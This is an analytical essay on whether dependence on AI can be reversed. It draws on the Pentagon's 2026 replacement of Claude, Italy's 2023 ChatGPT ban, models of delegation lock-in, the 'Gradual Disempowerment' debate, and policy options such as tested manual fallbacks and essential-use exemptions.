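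Hardly any government has tried to abandon a general-purpose technology, and the largest attempt, with fossil fuels, is still under way. Because there have been so few attempts, the lack of a successful one is weak evidence that success is impossible. It is better evidence that societies seldom want to try, which is unsurprising when the technology is useful to nearly everyone.

Some cases could also be unknown because the people who gave up a powerful technology lost a war to neighbours who kept it, and few of their records survived. Historians also tend to pay more attention to inventions that spread than to those that people dropped. The disappearance of carts lasted more than a thousand years, yet Bulliet found that scholars had paid it little attention.

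Thin records can also create false precedents. Perrin's account of Japan giving up guns persuaded many English-speaking readers who could not check the village gun registers, and some writers on arms control were still repeating it decades later. His account is also easier to remember than the fact that guns were licensed for scaring boar.

These doubts matter most for the distant past. Since the nineteenth century, governments have kept trade figures, censuses and industrial statistics, and foreign journalists have reported from almost everywhere. A village or religious community might still abandon a technology unnoticed, but historians could hardly have missed a modern country that gave up electricity or engines for good.

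## Replacing one AI supplier: the Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems. This is the clearest recorded case of an organisation giving up an AI product it depended on, although much of the record comes from statements by officials and contractors with a stake in the outcome.

In late 2024, Claude became the first large language model approved for classified military networks, and Anthropic signed a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Palantir, a software company that works closely with the military, hosted the model. In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on those networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The military could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok only on unclassified systems.

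The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The next week the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that no vendor should restrict how the military uses a critical capability (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). A San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but a Washington appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

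On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work within the same period. Davies could grant exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). This condition closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's test for essential uses.

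### What had to change

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was the easy part (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the department used Claude much like a chatbot. It sat on top of existing software and had no direct connection to weapons, which presumably made it easier to remove than a program that controlled other systems.

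Any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could handle classified material. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Trump's order, but in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

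A source told Reuters that Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its own Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets (Air Force Times, 2026). Maven contained prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Developers in the department had built their own agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps) to search vast amounts of data. They expected to lose these agents when they changed supplier. Many had also used Claude Code to write ordinary software.

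Staff also had to change their habits. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes, miss the different ones its replacement made, and so trust the new model too much at first. The heaviest users had the most to relearn, though learning a new model's faults should take far less time than learning to do the work without AI.

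### Forecasts and delays

Forecasts of how long the change would take varied widely, partly because they measured different things. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected the military to wait three months or longer for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off Claude in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

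Some users put off the change. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. A settlement would have made much of the work of switching unnecessary. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or to leave Anthropic in a way that allowed a quick return.

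Other staff complied because they feared for their careers. One official told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that in some cases they went back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to find information in large datasets, which Claude had been doing for them. The official considered this wasteful.

The deadline also moved. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the original six months would have ended on 27 August. Davies's March memo set a deadline of 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April restarted the 180 days, which extended everyone's deadline to 29 September.

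### How the replacement went

By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The removal took a little over seven months and finished more than five weeks after the original August target and about a week after the revised one.

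Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was therefore too long in this case. The department was fighting a war and had a presidential order to carry out, so it may have hurried approvals that would normally take much longer. It could also choose among several companies that already sold similar models and wanted the work.

Accounts differ on when the military stopped using Claude for its most sensitive work. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The summary describes that work as sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, which is much of what Maven does. Both accounts could be true only if the last tenth of the work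 ran on intelligence systems other than Maven.

It is also hard to tell how much performance the military lost. In February an official admitted that rival models "are just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the switch had no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

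Michael had led the department's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells the software, so both had reasons to play down any difficulty. But the rival models also had half a year to improve, so the performance gap may have been real in February but small by September.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The choice of model probably explains little of that twelvefold difference. The official also complained that the department's AI portal did not let users build agents or use AI inside their email.

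The removal would have been easier if the department had approved a second model for classified work in advance. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they might depend on one supplier with no alternative. He later called that reliance a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude, because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

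### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an earlier case, a government order led to a whole country losing access to an AI product overnight. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data. It saw no legal basis for the way the company collected data to train ChatGPT, and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes.

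In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, which suggests that some of the recovery came from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

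Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), uses data on more than 36,000 users and makes the first result look less secure. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These mixed effects are hard to reconcile with an average fall of one half.

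Neither paper can show what a long ban would do. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy blocked it, so few firms could have rebuilt their work around it, and Italians could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. They could also get around the block on their own computers, which Pentagon staff could hardly do on a classified network.

### Chinese open-weight models

American companies may face a larger version of the Pentagon's task if Congress turns against Chinese AI. Many of them use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report in which they called this a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the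 coding tool Cursor among their examples, and accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models that could replace them. They are arguing for early action, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. The Pentagon, however, needed only seven months to replace a model on some of the most tightly controlled networks in the world.

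Still, the commercial case could well be slower. The Pentagon could order its own staff and contractors to report where they used Claude, but no one has a similar list for the whole economy. A company that has trained a downloaded model further on its own data would have to repeat that work with another one. The Chinese developer also can't cut off a model that runs on the customer's own computers, which protects the customer from the kind of sudden loss the Pentagon feared but means that a ban would have to reach every user.

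### Dependence on AI after the switch

Replacing Claude was much like taking lead out of petrol, in that the Pentagon could change one component and keep the larger system. Claude did far more jobs than lead, but this was still possible because rival models could do the same jobs. Some parts needed rebuilding, as refrigerators did when manufacturers gave up CFCs. The Pentagon had changed suppliers, as Germany did after it lost Russian gas.

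The department expanded its use of AI while it was removing Claude. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Until then, Gemini had been the only leading model on the portal. One official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

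Having several suppliers makes the department less dependent on each company, but does not reduce its dependence on AI. Sankar gave a rough idea of how large that dependence might be. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours. If the 50 planners each worked eight hours a day for ten days, that is 4,000 hours of work compared with four.

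Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison covers only speed, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone checks the targets. But even if he exaggerated the time savings tenfold, going back to manual planning would slow the work far more than moving from one leading model to another. If the BBC's sources are right, the military kept using Claude in the war until other models could take over, so it did not have to find out how well its planners could work without any AI model.

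## Whether dependence on AI as a whole could be unwound

The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others, but no comparable record exists of a large organisation giving up AI altogether after years of relying on it. The evidence on a wider withdrawal is therefore indirect. It comes from the four measures (breadth, performance gap, equipment and skills), theoretical models, and the history of older technologies.

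### AI on the four measures

Many people use AI, but often lightly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Yet in the surveys mentioned earlier, only 17% of US firms used AI, and 13% of workers used it daily. None of these figures measures how much work would stop if AI disappeared. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails can go back to writing them itself, but a firm whose AI agents handle every customer complaint may no longer have the staff to take over.

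The gap between performance with and without AI varies enormously between tasks. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Mathematics is at the other extreme. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. Mathematicians who gave up AI would keep the proofs but would presumably return to roughly the old pace.

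Software matters more for dependence because so much other work relies on it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of a securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic sells Claude and is an extreme case, and more code may not mean more useful software. But even if the real gain were a tenth of that, the company would need four or five times as many engineers to produce as much useful software by hand.

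Those engineers would also have to maintain code that no person had written. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes agents that plan, write, test and revise software in repeated loops, soon overwriting or discarding some of their plans, notes and drafts. Someone taking over might therefore have the code but no record of why it was written that way. Schieferdecker also describes how developers increasingly write detailed specifications for agents and check the results against them. This would help, because people could use the same specifications and tests to repair a program or write a new one.

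*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm can replace experienced staff with AI and keep up its output while losing the people who could restore operations after a failure. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing the AI does not bring those people back. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how common the problem is.

AI hardware is a smaller obstacle. AI chips last about five years, so roughly a fifth of the stock would wear out each year if factories stopped making them. Many would probably run longer, and better software could get more out of the remaining chips, so the supply of AI would shrink more slowly than the number of chips.

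Data centres last for decades, and companies are building them fast. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centre demand will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of capacity. A data centre can do other kinds of computing, so its long life does not commit anyone to using AI. But its owners and lenders would have billions of dollars at stake, which would give them reason to oppose an exit from AI.

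Dependence on AI could be hardest to reverse in organisations redesigned around it. Most firms today have probably just added AI to existing jobs and could take it out again, much like the New England mills of 1900 that used an electric motor to turn their old shafts. An insurer that had closed its claims department and rebuilt its procedures around AI agents would find it harder to go back, as would a factory of 1930 that no longer had shafts.

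The best reason to think that withdrawal is still possible is that many workers still have the skills to work without AI. If careers last 40 years and hiring is steady, about 90% of today's workers started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they learned their first job without a chatbot. On the same assumptions, that share will fall to 65% by late 2036. The evidence that AI makes experienced people lose their skills permanently is weak so far, but the share will fall even if nobody forgets anything.

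### Would people keep the power to withdraw?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that dependence on AI could leave people without the practical power to withdraw from it, even if no AI system ever tried to seize control. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Competition pushes firms to hand over tasks and eventually decisions to AI, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary.

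A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that can ignore taxpayers because they live on oil income. Workers whose labor was no longer needed could not achieve much by striking, and police equipped with AI could make protest harder. By the time most people wanted to end their dependence on AI, they might have lost the power to force that change.

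The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If the state supported displaced workers, for example, they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a limit when the forbidden use is more valuable. A country that held back alone might also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues still think people can intervene now, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

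People can hand work to AI without losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep the right to decide, a usable replacement and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. These safeguards could disappear at different times. For example, a parliament might still have the legal right to switch off an AI system decades after the last people who could do its work had retired.

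The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower and more manageable change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products and from the spread of those products, during which people and organisations have to adapt. He expects the full effects to take decades, and in the meantime he wants governments to encourage adoption and make society more resilient.

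Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, rejects the idea that a technology's own logic determines its social effects. Many observers predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, but this had not happened when the guide appeared. Most observers also did not foresee the harm that some people suffered from companion chatbots. This record is a good reason to be wary of any long chain of predictions, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

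The 2026 evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. A low share of US firms use AI, which fits slow diffusion, but Anthropic's engineers quickly stopped writing most of their own code, which is evidence against it. A reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Slow diffusion would not make AI easy to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI as a normal technology, along with electricity and the internet, and societies depend heavily on both of those. American factories took about 40 years to reorganise around the electric motor and still came to depend on it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, societies could end up unable to do without it. A slow spread mainly gives people longer to decide which older methods to keep.

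### Resistance and differences between countries

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out the people who would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that all the paper's feedback loops make matters worse. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

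Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's ruling party controls both companies and public debate, so some countries might restrict AI while others press ahead. Fear of future AI could also change policy before the technology arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity". He accepts that resistance may fail, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still lead to disempowerment.

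This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but his examples offer limited hope of a full reversal. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the looms stayed. The screenwriters sought only rules on how studios use AI. Differences between countries may be more useful, because a country that adopted AI slowly would keep teachers and working methods that others could borrow, much as the US Merchant Marine Academy went on teaching celestial navigation after the Naval Academy stopped.

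### Models of lock-in through delegation

Several theorists have modelled how individual choices to delegate could add up to lasting dependence. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks they give to AI, p, both between 0 and 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

As in the model by Park and colleagues, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves, forget what they don't practise, and delegate more when the AI does better. Δ is the strength of forgetting, κ is how quickly people change their habits, and θₐ is the AI's skill. The two squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI perform.

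The model has two stable outcomes. People end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and complete delegation, depending on where they start. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is

p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − (1 − Δ)θₐ)

When Δ is 2, as in most of the paper's examples, and a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5, the tipping point is one third. Anyone who starts by delegating more than that moves towards full dependence. If both have a skill of 0.9, the tipping point is only about 5%. AI can also improve results at first but leave them worse in the long run than if the person had never used it. A better AI can make the early gains last longer, so the decline shows up later.

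The trap disappears if people delegate a fixed share p of their tasks, because skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) wherever it started. Someone who always delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up with two thirds of full skill, and someone who stops delegating eventually recovers all of it. Here too, people stay dependent only while they keep delegating, so a rule that kept delegation low would end their dependence. Huang and Vishnoi built the model to study general patterns and did not fit it to data from real people. The model also assumes that anyone who wants to practise has work to practise on.

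A firm has even less reason than an individual to stop using AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once AI does a job more cheaply than a particular worker, after allowing for risk, a firm that minimises costs will not return to that worker if conditions on the human side stay the same. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's list of changes that could bring the worker back is more useful, and includes better training, greater risk from AI and new regulation, all of which a government can influence.

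Competition can keep people from being careful even when they want to be. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the choice between checking AI's work and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for everyone. Suppose two firms earn 3 each if both check and 1 each if neither does. If only one checks, it earns 0 and its rival earns 5. Each firm earns more by skipping the checks whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 1. If an auditor fined firms 3 for skipping, each would always earn more by checking.

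Hila thinks that a lasting minority of careful users could prevent complete lock-in, and that the locked-in state may break down if undetected errors accumulate. Those users would be very important in a withdrawal from AI because they could teach the others.

A common objection to these models is that people who hand one skill to AI can spend the time on another. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill to their model. Total skill rose slightly, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. When AI was good at both, people in the model lost both. Calculators left students plenty of other mathematics to practise, but a general-purpose technology may leave people fewer other skills to practise.

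### Easier or harder than giving up fossil energy?

The supply of AI is unusually concentrated, whereas dozens of countries produce coal, oil or gas. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Only a few companies train the most capable models. This concentration means governments could count advanced chips at the factory, as they counted tonnes of CFCs. It also creates a few rich companies that have strong reasons to resist controls, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

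On present evidence, giving up generative AI would be much less painful than giving up oil. AI is also new enough that the world managed without chatbots in 2021, and most offices still have staff who remember how to work without them. Nobody alive has seen an industrial economy run without fossil fuel, and people can freeze or go hungry when fuel runs out.

Downloadable models make enforcement harder. A stock of CFCs shrinks as people use it or it leaks, but someone who has downloaded a model can copy it indefinitely. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a halt to chip production would gradually restrict them, but smaller ones run on ordinary computers.

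Rivalry between states may be a bigger obstacle. No government feared that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war, but many governments see AI as essential to military and economic power. Isolation protected Japan while its guns became outdated. A country that gave up AI today would lack that protection, so it would want proof that its rivals were giving it up too. Counting chips might provide some of that proof, though rivals could easily hide software.

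The most important difference is probably whether the alternatives are catching up. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars keep getting cheaper, so fossil fuel becomes easier to replace each year. The main alternatives to AI are human work and older software, and neither is improving nearly as fast as AI, so AI tends to become harder to replace over time. AI looks easier to give up than fossil energy today, but that advantage is likely to shrink.

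### Three ways to cut back

A society could try to leave AI altogether, remove it from chosen functions or stop its dependence from growing. All three need fallbacks that work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper about managing risk in firms, sensibly counts a manual fallback only if it has staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. It calls a fallback that exists only in a document "fictional". The paper also advises firms to build systems that can accept another supplier's model, which protects them against losing a supplier but doesn't help them work without AI.

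| | Fallbacks needed | What an essential-use list would contain |
|---|---|---|
| General exit | Staff and methods in nearly every sector at once, and engineers to take over AI-written software | Cyber defence, upkeep of AI-written code, some medical uses, aids for disabled people, and the suppliers of all these |
| Withdrawal from chosen functions | Trained people and working procedures in those functions | A few exceptions within each function |
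| Halt to further dependence | A tested fallback before AI takes over another critical job | New uses too urgent to wait for a fallback |

Officials planning a general exit would first have to decide what counts as AI. A ban on everything called AI could cover spam filters and weather forecasting as well as chatbots. Organisations also could not turn to each other for help, as Irish hospitals did after the 2021 cyberattack on the country's health service, because they would all be giving up AI at the same time.

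The list of exemptions would soon grow. Banks and hospitals would need AI to defend themselves against criminals who had kept downloaded models. Firms would need it to maintain AI-written programs until people could take over or replace them. These uses could pass the Montreal Protocol's test for essential uses, but they would require capable models, which would keep AI developers, data centres and chip factories in business. A phase-out could begin with deadlines for the uses that are easy to give up, but its last stages would depend on alternatives that do not yet exist.

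Withdrawing AI from chosen functions is far more practical than withdrawing it altogether. The Netherlands and Germany set a precedent by returning to paper ballots, and the European Union has banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025. Governments might keep AI out of criminal sentencing, school examinations or decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Judges, examiners and officers can still do this work, though they would have to keep doing it regularly. Governments might make exceptions for software that reads exam questions aloud to a blind student or interprets for a defendant. AI would be harder to remove from missile defence, because people may have too little time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile.

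Even a narrow withdrawal can be incomplete; for example, a judge barred from consulting AI will still read arguments that lawyers wrote with it. Armed forces would also be reluctant to give up any function that their rivals had automated. Narrow withdrawal will probably work best where people value human judgement for its own sake, as the German court valued a count that any citizen could follow.

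Halting further dependence on AI would leave existing uses in place but keep a later reversal possible. A regulator could require a hospital, bank or power company to show that it has a working fallback before it hands another critical task to AI. Exemptions would cover urgent cases, such as a new treatment that no doctor could provide unaided or a defence against a new kind of cyberattack. Each exemption should expire unless renewed, as those for CFC inhalers did.

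Pausing the development of better models would not by itself stop dependence on AI from growing. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people can slide into full dependence on an AI that never improves, because they keep delegating more to it. Stopping that growth would require limits on what organisations delegate, and the limits would have to bind competitors too, or careful organisations would lose business. This would be easiest now, while most of the people who would staff the fallbacks already know the work.

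Regulators do not yet know how many existing fallbacks would fail in practice. An organisation could test its own by switching off its AI for a day, with warning and with safety-critical systems left on, and recording which tasks stopped, slowed down or carried on as before. If enough organisations did this and published the results, governments could measure dependence directly, which they cannot do with surveys of how many people use AI.
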